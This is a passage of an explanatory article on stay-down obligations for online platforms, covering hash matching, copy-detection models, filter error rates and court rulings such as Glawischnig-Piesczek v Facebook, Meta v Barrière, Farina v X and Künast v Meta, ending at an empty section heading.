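# Stay-down obligations and what they demand of AI content filtering systems

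## What a stay-down obligation is and how platforms recognise a copy

A stay-down obligation requires an online platform to prevent content already found unlawful, or copies of it, from reappearing on its service. Courts and legislatures have created such duties for defamatory posts, copyright works and intimate image abuse, which means sharing, or threatening to share, a sexual or nude image of a person without consent. Large platforms need software to meet these duties because their staff cannot look at everything users upload.

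Suppose a court rules that a photograph on a social network is unlawful, and the network deletes the post. A week later, a different user uploads the same photograph with a strip cropped from every side. Anyone who saw the original would recognise it at once, but it arrives as a new file, from a new account, at a new web address, none of which appear in the court's decision.

### Takedown and stay-down

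Under the ordinary rule, called notice and takedown, the network need do nothing about the cropped photograph until someone complains again. A platform must remove a specific item once somebody has told it about that item. In EU law the rule follows from Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 (full text on EUR-Lex). A host is not liable for what its users store as long as it does not know that the material is illegal. Once it knows, it keeps its protection only if it acts quickly to remove the material or block access to it. The Digital Services Act, which took over these rules, keeps the same condition in Article 6 (Council of the European Union, 2022). Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that a notice must be precise enough for a diligent company to identify and assess the content, and that a general awareness that some users store illegal things does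 not count as knowledge.

Under notice and takedown, the injured person has to find the copies. In the United States, copyright holders must watch for infringing copies and report them, and the law does not require platforms to monitor for them, according to *Copyright & Intellectual Property*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for trust and safety staff. *Will Notice and Notice Survive*, a paper on Canadian copyright law, contrasts this with Canada's "notice and notice" system, in which the intermediary passes the complaint on to the user, and with the EU's Copyright Directive. The paper describes the directive as in effect a "notice and stay down" regime, because platforms must keep specific works off their sites when the rightsholder asks.

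A stay-down obligation makes the platform responsible for finding copies of unlawful material. In *Notice and stay-down orders and impact on online platforms*, the British internet lawyer Graham Smith describes the legal question as whether a court can make a host detect and remove the same or similar material elsewhere on its service, beyond the copies that someone has identified. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained why victims might need such an order in *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), a defamation case. It pointed to a genuine risk that other users would reproduce a post on a social network after a court had ruled it illegal. It reasoned that unless an order also covered slightly reworded versions, the victim might have to start one set of proceedings after another.

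### The ban on general monitoring

To catch the cropped photograph as it arrives, the network has to compare every incoming picture with the forbidden one, so stay-down runs into a rule as old as notice and takedown. Article 15 of the e-Commerce Directive prohibited member states from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor the information they store or to actively seek signs of illegal activity. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act now contains this ban, and a recital to the Act extends it to obligations that are general in practice, even if no law describes them that way. General monitoring here means checking everything users post for anything unlawful.

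The same legislation deliberately leaves a gap in the ban on general monitoring. Article 14 of the directive allowed courts and authorities to require a host to "terminate or prevent an infringement", so an order could cover future infringements. Recital 47 stated that the ban does not concern monitoring obligations "in a specific case". The Digital Services Act repeats both points. Until 2019, as Smith notes, it was unclear whether a stay-down order fell within this gap or breached Article 15.

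The CJEU held that a stay-down order can be compatible with the ban on general monitoring. When a competent court has examined a particular piece of information and declared it illegal, that counts as a specific case, and the court may order the host to remove or block identical content, whoever posts it. The order may also cover equivalent content, meaning a post that differs in form but conveys essentially the same message, as long as the host does not have to assess it independently.

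Critics had read the ban differently. Angelopoulos, in a study of the proposal that became the Copyright Directive, argued that content recognition technology must monitor the behaviour of all a provider's users, and that a legal requirement to use it would therefore breach Article 15. According to a Council of Europe publication on internet filtering, blocking a known web address that a person has chosen to blacklist does not engage Article 15, but newer tools such as fingerprinting are harder to reconcile with it.

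Angelopoulos and the Court agree on how the filtering works but disagree about the word "general". Angelopoulos applies it to the material the platform checks, which is every upload, while the Court applies it to the content the platform is searching for. On the Court's reading, a single photograph that a judge has already examined is a very specific target. That reading is the law, so the legality of an order depends on how tightly it defines its target. Under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, an order against illegal content must contain clear information for locating it, such as an exact web address, with additional information where necessary. A copy that nobody has uploaded yet has no address, so a stay-down order must rely on the additional information to identify it.

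### Four ways of recognising content

Suppose the network receives an order covering the photograph and its copies. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file and that matches only if the file is exactly the same. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the UK's communications regulator, describes the "avalanche effect", in which changing one pixel produces a completely different code. The network stores the codes of known unlawful items in a hash database and checks the code of each upload against it, so it doesn't have to keep the unlawful images themselves. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on moderating encrypted services, calls this matching exact for all practical purposes. But the cropped photograph would not match, and neither would an uncropped copy that a messaging app had compressed.

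A perceptual hash recognises the second of those copies but often misses the first. The software computes the code from how the picture looks, so similar pictures get similar codes. In a simplified example from Ofcom, the software turns a picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It then writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than average, which gives a 25-digit code. Hash functions in real use are less crude and produce longer codes. Meta's PDQ, for example, produces 256 digits and a quality score that flags nearly featureless pictures, which are more likely to match something by accident. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a review of automated content analysis, described PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College in 2009, as the most widespread tool of this type against child sexual abuse material.

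Because the codes of two similar pictures are rarely identical, somebody must decide how similar is similar enough. That setting is the match threshold. For many hashes the distance between two codes is the number of digits in which they differ, and the system reports a match when

distance(code of the upload, code in the database) ≤ threshold.

With a threshold of three, two of Ofcom's 25-digit codes would match if they differed in two places but not if they differed in eight. Ofcom notes that the right threshold depends on the use, since a platform may care more about avoiding wrong matches in some cases and about missing fewer copies in others.

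Perceptual hashes usually still match a picture after everyday changes such as conversion to another format, a modest loss of quality or a small added logo. But each hash describes the whole frame, so a large crop can prevent a match. The hash also does not identify what a picture shows. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. Unrelated pictures sometimes share a hash even when nobody has tampered with either.

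The reliability of a match also depends on the database entry. If possessing the original image is a crime, the platform cannot keep a copy for comparison, so moderators may be unable to verify that the upload matches it or that the entry belonged in the database.

A copy-detection model is a neural network trained to recognise altered copies of the same image or video. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) distinguishes two designs. A descriptor converts each image into a list of numbers, and software then compares the lists much as it compares hashes. A matcher takes two images together and decides whether one is a copy of the other, so the network must run once for every pair, which takes a lot of computation when the database is long. SSCD, a widely used descriptor trained on heavily altered pictures, represents an image as 512 numbers. Such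 models still miss copies. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested a range of methods on altered images, with the threshold set so that about one comparison in ten million would produce a false match. The best copy detectors found 75.5 percent of the altered images.

Evidence from outside moderation suggests how many copies a perceptual hash misses that SSCD can find. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images for training image generators, reports removing duplicates with a perceptual hash and then discarding a further 5.22 million images after running SSCD on the rest. These included re-framed scenes, pictures with an added logo and pictures with altered colours. Pairs with an SSCD similarity above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, while those below it were merely related in subject.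 General-purpose image models, which are trained to recognise what a picture is about, also cope with heavy geometric changes, but Kazempourradi and colleagues warn that they risk matching different photographs of the same object.

The fourth tool, a classifier, identifies what kind of content an item is without a reference copy, so it can flag an unlawful image that nobody has reported before. Google's Content Safety API, which grades how severe a disturbing image is, does this alongside the matching of known files. Classifiers are poorly suited to stay-down. A classifier for nudity can detect that the cropped photograph contains nudity, but not that it is the photograph the court ruled on. A duty to search for a whole kind of content is also much closer to general monitoring than a duty to search for one picture. *SoK* found evidence that classifiers typically have a higher false positive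 rate than perceptual hashes, with the caution that this might not hold for the best classifiers.

Cryptographic hashes, perceptual hashes and copy-detection models compare one file with another and do not take account of the context of the post: who is posting, with what caption, and for what purpose. Better engineering does not remove this limitation. It hardly matters for child sexual abuse material, because no caption makes the image lawful, but it matters a great deal for defamation, copyright and footage of violence. A newspaper may reproduce an unlawful photograph to report the judgment, and the person in it may post it to complain. The CJEU reasoned that a defamatory statement is illegal because of its message, not because it uses a certain combination of words, and Smith adds that the same words in another context may not defame anyone. A classifier can take the caption into account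 if its builders supply it, but it then makes the sort of judgement that the Court did not want to force on hosts.

### False positives, precision and recall

Errors come in two kinds. A false positive is an item that the system flags wrongly, and a false negative is one that it should have flagged and missed. Three measures describe how often they occur:

False positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

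Precision = unlawful copies flagged ÷ all items flagged

Recall = unlawful copies flagged ÷ all unlawful copies

People most often overrate a filter by confusing its false positive rate with its precision. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 100 are unlawful copies, and its filter has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The filter flags 95 of the copies and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless uploads. Only 95 of the roughly 1,095 flagged items are copies, so precision is about 9 percent. If the platform blocks everything the filter flags, it blocks more than ten harmless uploads for each unlawful one.

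The cause is the rarity of the target. Writing *p* for the share of uploads that are unlawful copies, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

precision = (*p* × *r*) ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

When *p* is one in ten thousand, *f* must fall to about the same value before half of the flags are correct. With recall fixed at 95 percent, the example changes as follows.

| False positive rate | Harmless items flagged | Copies flagged | Precision |
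|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

Statisticians call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied it to computer security in 2000, arguing that a network intrusion detector needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low that rate must be. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a study of the automated screening of air passengers, concludes that EU courts and legislators also struggle to account for the fallacy.

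The size of the hash database matters as much as the quality of the hash, because the filter compares every upload with every entry and each comparison could produce a false match. For services that trace a picture back to its source, Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that a database of millions of items needs a false-match rate of one in ten million per comparison, or lower. At that rate, if errors were independent, a list of 10,000 entries would produce the 0.1 percent in the example, a list containing only the court's photograph would wrongly flag one upload in ten million, and a list of a million entries would wrongly flag nearly one in ten. Real errors are not independent. In the tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, most false matches came from near-identical pictures in a product catalogue, so a service with many lookalike images will do worse than this arithmetic suggests. Even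 so, complying with an order about one image is far less technically demanding than checking uploads against a shared database.

A platform can miss fewer copies by loosening the match threshold, but this usually lowers precision. The *MONET* figures suggest why, since most pairs of images had a similarity below about 0.5 and the near-duplicates formed a long tail towards 1. Lowering the threshold slightly within the thin region between the two groups reduces precision only a little. Lowering it further brings in unrelated pictures, and each step then admits a few more altered copies and a great many harmless items. If a looser threshold in the example raised recall from 95 to 99 percent and the false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, the filter would catch four more copies but flag about 4,000 more harmless uploads, and precision would fall to 2 percent.

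Human review is the usual remedy for false matches. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a Microsoft report on establishing where media come from, concludes that fingerprinting, its term for perceptual hash matching, cannot give high-confidence results but remains valuable for manual forensic work in high-risk cases. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* asks for more human review where a service sets its matching to favour recall. At 9 percent precision, a reviewer opens eleven or twelve items on average to find one copy.

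These measures count matching errors and do not show whether a matched post is unlawful. Suppose that 20 of the 95 copies in the example appear in news reports or in complaints by the person pictured, and that those posts are lawful. The filter has matched them correctly, so they do not lower its precision. Removing them is still overblocking, the removal or blocking of lawful content by a measure aimed at unlawful content. At a false positive rate of 0.001 percent, the filter's precision is 90 percent, yet only 75 of its 105 flags, or 71 percent, are for unlawful posts. Lowering the false positive rate further would not spare the 20 lawful posts, because they are real copies.

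## Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook and the orders that followed

The case that settled whether EU courts may order stay-down concerned a single comment on Facebook. On 3 April 2016 a user shared an article from the Austrian news site oe24.at about the Greens' support for keeping a minimum income for refugees. Facebook generated a preview with the headline, a short summary and a photograph of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the Greens in the Austrian parliament. The user added a comment about her that anyone on Facebook could read. It called her a "lousy traitor", a "corrupt oaf" and a member of a "fascist party", according to *The CJEU's new filtering case, the Terrorist Content Regulation* by Daphne Keller, a Stanford lawyer who specialises in platform regulation.

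In July 2016 Glawischnig-Piesczek asked Facebook to delete the comment. Facebook left it up, she sued, and on 7 December the Commercial Court in Vienna issued an interim order requiring Facebook to stop distributing photographs of her if the accompanying text repeated the accusations word for word or with equivalent meaning. Facebook blocked the original post in Austria. The Higher Regional Court then narrowed the order, keeping the part about identical accusations but requiring Facebook to act on equivalent ones only after someone had brought them to its attention.

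Both sides appealed to the Austrian Supreme Court. Under that court's case law, a host that knew of one infringement could face an order covering posts it had not yet seen, because the first infringement showed that others might follow. The judges were unsure whether EU law allowed this and referred the question to the CJEU, which ruled on 3 October 2019 in case C-18/18.

### The Court's reasoning

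The CJEU first explained that a host's protection from liability does not protect it from injunctions, so Glawischnig-Piesczek did not have to show that Facebook owed her damages. Article 18 of the e-Commerce Directive requires member states to provide quick court actions that end "any" alleged infringement and prevent "any" further harm. The Court read this wording as giving member states particularly broad discretion, so the main remaining obstacle to an order was the ban on general monitoring.

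The Court had little difficulty with identical content. An Austrian court had already declared the comment illegal, so searching for it counted as a specific case.

An injunction can cover equivalent content only if the message "diverges very little" from the original. Under paragraph 45, the injunction must also identify specific elements for the host to look for, such as the name of the person defamed, the circumstances in which a court found the infringement, and content equivalent to what that court declared illegal. Any difference in wording must be small enough that the host does not have to make an "independent assessment" of the post.

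In paragraph 46, the Court reasoned that this burden was not excessive because the host searches only for posts that contain the listed elements and does not have to judge them itself, since it can use automated search tools and technologies. The Court did not name a tool or set a required level of accuracy.

The last issue was the territorial scope of removal orders. Facebook had blocked the post only in Austria. The Court found no territorial limit in the directive, so a national court may order removal worldwide, as long as it respects the relevant international law.

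### Lawful copies and the missing reviewer

In paragraph 46 the Court weighed the victim's protection against the burden on the host. Automation helps with both, since software finds copies faster than staff do and spares the host from judging each post. The Court did not discuss the interests of people who repeat the words for lawful reasons in that paragraph.

If an Austrian newspaper reported on the case and posted the article on Facebook, quoting the insults, the post would contain Glawischnig-Piesczek's name and the offending words. Unlike a fresh insult, it would probably also describe the circumstances in which the court found the infringement. If Facebook used the Court's three examples as literal search terms, they would match the news report better than the abuse. The report legally falls outside the order because it does not convey the message that she is a traitor. But somebody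 has to read the article to see that, and under the Court's test no order can depend on Facebook doing so. The same problem arises for critics who quote the comment to condemn it and satirists who borrow its phrases.

Keller concludes that the ruling in effect removes human review from any filter a court can impose. A court can make Facebook run the software but cannot make its employees check what the software removes. Facebook may still check voluntarily, but its incentive is weak because leaving an unlawful copy up breaches the injunction and taking a lawful post down does not. Keller concedes that human review does not guarantee correct decisions, since experts suspect that reviewers often just approve what the machine decided, but she considers a flawed filter with no review the greater threat.

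She also compares two ways Facebook might have complied. Blocking every post containing the three phrases would remove news coverage, political commentary and teasing between friends. The Vienna Commercial Court's version covered only posts that also included a photograph of the plaintiff, so it would presumably lead to fewer mistakes. To apply it to any photograph of her, however, Facebook would have to intrude further on privacy by running facial recognition on pictures posted by its other users, including pictures of people who have no account.

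Keller illustrates the scale of filtering errors with a filter that is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. Facebook's users posted over half a million comments a minute when she wrote, so such a filter would make 500 wrong decisions a minute, or 720,000 a day. This figure applies to a filter that misjudges ordinary posts at random. A filter enforcing an order about one politician and three phrases would flag far fewer posts. Most of them would contain the phrases, so the main danger is to posts that quote them lawfully.

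*CJEU judgment in Facebook Ireland case is threat to online free speech*, a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, makes a similar objection about filters that search text. The statement also doubts that Facebook could find identical posts without searching everyone's posts, and warns that worldwide orders would let one country's courts decide what people in other countries may read, even in countries where the post is lawful.

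The Court's earlier rulings give some support to the doubt about searching everyone's posts. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), it said that a platform could not be required to carry out "active monitoring of all the data of each of its customers". In *SABAM v Netlog*, a copyright filtering case, it warned that a filter might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. Keller points out that the 2019 judgment does not cite or discuss the eBay standard, although the order it approved would seemingly require Facebook to monitor every post by every customer. The Court also did not examine whether the order complied with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, leaving that to national courts. No civil society group took part in the case. Keller sees this as a structural weakness, because the plaintiff wants the filter and the platform may be selling its own automated analysis to advertisers,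 so neither has much reason to tell a judge how often filters fail.

In her later article, *Facebook Filters, Fundamental Rights, and the CJEU's Glawischnig-Piesczek Ruling*, Keller concludes that courts will find it difficult to write an injunction that both follows the Court's guidance on monitoring and satisfies fundamental rights. Footage made by extremists is among the hardest cases, since journalists, historians and human rights organisations all reuse it.

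Supporters of the ruling can cite the Court's point that a victim should not have to bring one case after another. They can also argue that the loss of lawful quotations is small enough to accept, and that affected users can complain. IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter from the European Audiovisual Observatory, reports that Facebook and digital rights activists called equivalent content "a vague concept", while others welcomed the judgment because it does not oblige hosts to search and monitor everything.

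The reply works against a rule that makes victims sue over every copy, which the Vienna Higher Regional Court had not proposed. Under its version of the order, Glawischnig-Piesczek would have needed one judgment, after which Facebook would have had to remove any reworded copy that she or anyone else reported. The Supreme Court asked the CJEU about this arrangement in its third question, which the CJEU did not answer because it had already approved a broader order. The notice-based version leaves the victim to find the copies, each of which may circulate for days first, but a person looks at each reworded post before Facebook removes it.

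The automatic version also protects victims less than it seems to. Keller observes that for a machine to recognise equivalent content reliably and without supervision, the order has to specify that content so exactly that it barely differs from identical content. A new insult with the same meaning but none of the listed words would escape the filter, and the victim would have to go back to court.

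### The Austrian Supreme Court and the newsreader's photograph

The Austrian Supreme Court applied the ruling in a dispute over political criticism of ORF, Austria's public broadcaster. *Cease and desist order against hosting provider* (Iacino, 2020) describes the decision of 30 March 2020, case 4Ob36/20b. A Freedom Party politician had posted an edited photograph of a well-known ORF newsreader. ORF owned the rights to the photograph. The edited version included a picture of Pinocchio with a long nose and text describing ORF as a place where lies become news. ORF asked Facebook several times to delete the post, without success. It then sought a preliminary injunction requiring Facebook to prevent other people from distributing the photograph together with the allegation that ORF spreads fake news, or any similar claim.

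All three levels of court granted the order. The Supreme Court considered it specific enough because it clearly described the behaviour that had to stop. Under the court's test, a post has an "identical meaning" if a non-expert can immediately see that it is essentially the same as the unlawful one, or if technical means can establish this.

The first half of that test softens Keller's conclusion. If a layperson can tell at a glance whether two posts are the same, a quick look by an employee is presumably not the "independent assessment" that the CJEU ruled out. But a glance shows only that a post contains the photograph and the accusation, and a newspaper article about the lawsuit would contain both. The test also doesn't help with "any similar claim". Software can easily find the photograph, since it is one known image, but somebody still has to decide whether a caption calling ORF biased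 is similar enough to one calling it a liar.

The Supreme Court confined the injunction to Austria, although the CJEU had allowed a wider one. It did so because Austrian copyright protects ORF only in Austria and ORF had not said how far beyond Austria it wanted its reputation protected.

### Meta v Groupe Lucien Barrière

A French dispute produced the most precisely worded of these orders. In late 2023 Groupe Lucien Barrière, which runs casinos and hotels, found advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger that used its trademarks to promote an online casino app, although French law prohibits online casinos. On 5 and 7 January 2024 a bailiff recorded at least 2,400 such advertisements from several hundred advertiser profiles, all published since 1 November, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Ordonnance de référé rétractation* (2024). Barrière had already reported more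 than a hundred accounts, and complained in its application that dozens of new profiles appeared every day.

On 11 January, without hearing Meta, a judge ordered the company to filter out gambling advertisements that used Barrière's marks and came from unauthenticated advertisers. The order covered exact reproductions and twelve listed misspellings of the name, and applied worldwide until the end of any civil or criminal proceedings. Two weeks later Meta told Barrière that the advertisements it had complained of were no longer accessible, but refused to prevent new ones, arguing that a host has no duty of general monitoring. Meta then asked the court to withdraw the order.

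Meta argued that the criteria were vague, that its technology could not apply them and that employees would have to assess every advertisement by hand. On 27 March 2024, while the judge was considering the case, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled in another dispute that a court may not impose a general search that requires a host to make its own assessment. Meta claimed that the ruling settled the matter in its favour.

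The judge disagreed and on 24 April rewrote the filter. Meta had to stop an advertisement only if it met three conditions together:

- Meta's existing automatic review identified it as promoting online gambling or social casino games, as Meta's own advertising standards define them.
- It reproduced one of the two Barrière trademarks exactly, in the text or the image.
- The advertiser's account lacked Meta's "Meta Verified" label.

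The judge dropped the misspellings as disproportionate, limited the order to advertisements aimed at the public in the European Union, and set its duration at twelve months.

The judge relied mainly on Meta's own documents. According to them, Meta uses automated technology to check advertisements, including their images, video and text, before publication, and requires prior permission for gambling advertisements. Meta objected that software cannot tell whether a gambling advertisement is lawful, but the judge replied that Meta already dealt with this by demanding proof from the advertiser. Meta also objected that software cannot tell whether an advertiser has the right to use a trademark. The judge answered that Barrière did not advertise online gambling under these marks, and that the examples of genuine Barrière advertisements Meta had submitted were for shows. Advertisers could still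 contest a block they thought unjustified.

The three conditions also produce fewer false positives than a search for the trademark alone would. *Barrière* is the ordinary French word for a barrier or fence, so a filter that looked only for the word would block advertisements for garden fences. Under the order, a fence advertisement is blocked only if Meta's classifier mistakes it for gambling.

Combining conditions lowers recall, because a fraudulent advertisement gets through if the software fails on any one of them. If the classifier and the trademark search each caught 95 percent of fraudulent advertisements, and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch about 90 percent. Removing the misspellings lowers the figure further. Meta argued that the filter was pointless because dishonest users could get around it, but the judge did not accept that as a reason to have no filter.

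The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the April order in full on 28 January 2026. *Meta ordered to implement filtering measures for false advertising for online gambling* (Blocman, 2026) reports that the court treated gambling advertising as a gambling activity, which the e-Commerce Directive does not cover. The court therefore held that Meta could not rely on the ban on general monitoring in either the directive or the Digital Services Act. This reasoning does not help victims of defamation or owners of brands imitated to sell products unrelated to gambling.

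Other accounts of the ruling put more weight on reasoning that could apply in other cases. MLex's *Meta Platforms must block trademark-infringing ads, Paris Appeal Court rules* (2026) reports that the Digital Services Act does not shield Meta from targeted and proportionate injunctions. UNIFAB (2026) summarises the test as whether automatic filtering is possible, targeted and proportionate. UNIFAB is a French association that defends intellectual property, and it gave the decision its prize for the best judgment of the year. UNIFAB says the appeal judges also dismissed Meta's offer of a tool for reporting infringing ads, because the order was meant to prevent publication, not to make later removal easier.

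Unlike the CJEU in 2019, the appeal judges could consider how the filter had worked in practice. According to DWF's *Newsletter Tech / Data* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, they found that the order had reduced the offending advertisements and that Meta had not shown it to be disproportionate to the company's means. The reduction is evidence that the filter catches some fraudulent advertisements, but it doesn't show how many lawful ones were also stopped, although the three conditions make it likely that there were few.

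### Farina v X

In an Irish case, the applicant asked for much more. Eduardo Jardel Furlan Farina is a cryptocurrency analyst in Athens who had 170,000 followers on X. X suspended his account in July 2025 for "ban evasion", meaning an attempt to get around an earlier sanction. Farina had impersonated a verified account in 2022, which he said he did to test X's defences. He complained that hundreds of accounts were now impersonating him and that some of his followers had lost money to them.

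On 11 September, after hearing only Farina's side, Mr Justice Max Barrett of the Irish High Court granted temporary orders requiring X to restore the account and take down about 400 alleged impostors. The Irish Times' *X gets stay on temporary orders requiring it to reinstate account* (2025) reports that X's lawyers told the court the next day that some of the 400 might be genuine, and that the order required X to make a value judgment based on a legal right that no court had yet established. The judge suspended his orders while he considered the matter.

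According to *High Court* in Irish Legal News, Farina also wanted X to suspend, block or otherwise prevent any future account that impersonated him or used a name "confusingly similar" to his. X replied that thousands of variations of the name could be considered confusingly similar, that new accounts open constantly, and that it could never confirm full compliance. It already had a tool for impersonation complaints that checks the complainant's identity. X said that if it searched for impostors itself, employees would have to keep reviewing the accounts its software flagged, including legitimate ones.

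The judge refused both requests in his judgment of 24 September 2025. The requests would have forced X to take positive steps, so Farina had to show a strong case that he was likely to win at trial. He had identified no contract term or statute that obliged X to do what he asked. Money could compensate him if he won later, whereas the proposed monitoring could harm an unknown number of innocent users.

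Accounts of the judgment differ on whether the judge decided that the injunction would breach the ban on general monitoring. Casemine's *No Proactive Monitoring Injunctions Under the Digital Services Act*, a commentary that cites the judgment paragraph by paragraph, quotes him as calling a finding of incompatibility with Article 8 "unavoidable" for the application as Farina had framed it. Decisis, a legal summary service, also reports that the injunction would have imposed an unlawful general monitoring obligation. Irish Legal News reports that the judge declined to decide the point because he could refuse the orders on other grounds. Either way, the refusal did not depend on Article 8, so the case is weaker authority on the ban than some commentary implies. The judge made clear that a court will not redraft an applicant's request to bring it within the law.

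### What each order asked the software to find

| Order | What the platform had to look for | What called for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Commercial Court, 2016 | Photographs of Glawischnig-Piesczek beside the accusations, or words with equivalent meaning | Whether new wording meant the same |
| Austrian Supreme Court, 2020 | ORF's photograph with the fake-news allegation, or a similar claim | Whether a claim was similar |
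| Paris, 2024, upheld in 2026 | Advertisements that Meta's software classed as gambling, with Barrière's exact marks, from unverified accounts | Nothing beyond Meta's existing review |
| Farina v X, 2025, refused | Accounts impersonating Farina or using a confusingly similar name | Who was genuine, and which names would confuse |

The outcomes differed mostly because the Paris order gave the software fixed things to look for and Farina's request did not. But the Paris judge also removed the twelve misspellings as disproportionate, even though software can search for twelve listed words as easily as for one. A court may therefore refuse to let software block something even when the software can find it.

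It also does not explain the Austrian order, which covers "any similar claim" and is hardly more exact than "confusingly similar". The Austrian case differed because a court had ruled on a particular post. ORF had persuaded the judges, at least provisionally, that the edited photograph infringed its rights, so Facebook could compare new posts with it. No court had examined Farina's 400 alleged impostors, and X thought some of them were real people. Barrière fell in between. The tribunal had found only that infringement was likely, but Meta did not dispute this. The filter covered new advertisements that no judge had seen, as long as they met the three conditions. That goes further than searching for copies of a post already found unlawful, but it was acceptable because almost nobody could lawfully publish advertisements that met those conditions.

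Evidence about the technology also mattered. In Paris, Meta's advertising standards contradicted its claim that the filter was impossible. In Dublin, Farina's lawyers offered no evidence to counter X's sworn evidence about the limits of automated detection. According to Casemine, they compared the task to monitoring for child protection, and the judge would not accept that argument as a substitute for evidence. An applicant who had brought an expert and asked X to block, for example, exact copies of Farina's name and profile picture on unverified accounts would have had a better chance on the monitoring point, though not on the others.

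Stay-down also suits advertisements. Meta reviews them before publication anyway, it knows who is paying, and a wrongly blocked advertiser loses a sale or a few days. The comment about Glawischnig-Piesczek and the Pinocchio picture of the newsreader were political speech, where quotation and mockery are common and a wrong removal silences someone in an argument. The courts left the most for software to interpret in those two cases, even though they are where a reader's judgement is most important.

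## Künast v Meta and the Russmedia ruling

In the Austrian case, the Vienna Higher Regional Court would have let Facebook wait for a complaint before acting on reworded insults. Two Frankfurt courts went further and ordered Facebook's owner, Meta, to find every version of an invented quotation itself, although the victim had reported only some of them. Meta appealed, and the case is still open more than five years after it began because German judges are unsure how much searching EU law lets them demand. The CJEU made the question harder in December 2025, when it ruled against Russmedia, the owner of a Romanian classified-advertising site. The court derived duties to check content from data protection law, where the usual protections for hosts do not apply.

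### The sentence Künast never said

In 2010 Renate Künast, a Green politician and former federal agriculture minister, took part in a television discussion with the author Thilo Sarrazin and Aygül Özkan, then a Christian Democrat politician. When Sarrazin got Özkan's surname wrong, Künast told him that integration starts with him, as a German, remembering her name for once. *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026) traces the false quotation attributed to Künast to this remark. Somebody apparently changed it to "Integration starts with you, as a German, learning Turkish".

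By 2015 Facebook users were sharing the sentence as a meme. *BGH verhandelt Haftung von Facebook für Falschzitate* (Schebitz, 2026) describes it as a photograph of Künast with her name, her party's name and the quotation. Künast posted a correction on Facebook that year, but the meme kept reappearing in many versions and under many web addresses. Some users added insults in the description or the comments, according to *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook*, an AFP news report on Unternehmen-Heute.

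Künast reported several copies and Meta deleted them, but others stayed online. She sued in April 2021 with support from HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse. Nobody disputed that the quotation was false, so the parties argued mainly about who had to look for the remaining copies. At a hearing in October 2026, Künast said that a private person could not hire 30 people to search the world for posts with the same meaning.

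### What the Frankfurt courts ordered

The Frankfurt Regional Court ruled for Künast on 8 April 2022 and ordered Meta to find and delete all variants of the meme, without Künast having to report each one or supply its web address. *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks' liability for memes* (Etteldorf, 2025) reports that the order covered any content "identical and similar in essence" to the meme reproduced in the decision. The court also awarded Künast 10,000 euros. On 25 January 2024 the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court upheld most of the ruling but overturned the award. Both sides then appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

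German lawyers call the idea behind "similar in essence" the core theory. An injunction covers later acts that share the core of the unlawful one, so changing an unimportant detail does not avoid it. The Federal Court had already required hosts to prevent repeated infringements of trademarks and copyright. It had not done so for false quotations, and in a data protection case in 2023 it held that a platform's duties begin only when someone reports a specific unlawful item.

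HateAid's *Letzte Instanz BGH* (2025), a press release from Künast's side, says Meta argued against the order that it lacked the technical means and that victims should find and report the copies themselves. The Regional Court rejected this, partly citing new possibilities in AI and image recognition. AFP reports a narrower claim by Meta, that automated comparison alone would not work and it would have to use moderators. Neither HateAid nor Etteldorf mentions an error rate or a test of any software on versions of the meme. Judging by their accounts, the parties argued much more about whether suitable tools existed than about how often those tools would be wrong.

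The parties also had legal reasons to describe the technology as they did. Since *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, courts may not order a host to assess a reworded post independently. Meta's defence is therefore stronger if a person would have to look at each post, and Künast's claim is stronger if software is enough. The automatic checks that undermined Meta's argument in the Barrière case would not settle this dispute, because they look for breaches of advertising rules and do not establish that Meta can tell whether two political memes mean the same thing.

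Hamburg's data protection authority, in *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026), cites the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court's judgment for the view that AI can do most of the detection but a final human check may still be necessary. This departs from Keller's reading of the CJEU, under which a court cannot require Facebook's employees to check what a filter finds. The Frankfurt approach protects corrections and news reports better, but it costs Meta more and may require the assessment that the CJEU excluded.

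The order gave Meta a standard and one example for judging borderline versions, but no list of permitted changes. Meta objected that the standard was too vague and technically impossible to apply, and that filtering on this scale could remove lawful posts. The objection about vagueness has some force. A version with different colours clearly repeats the meme, but replacing "Turkish" with "Arabic" creates a new false quotation with a similar point, and lawyers could disagree about whether its core is the same.

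### The Hirschhausen decision

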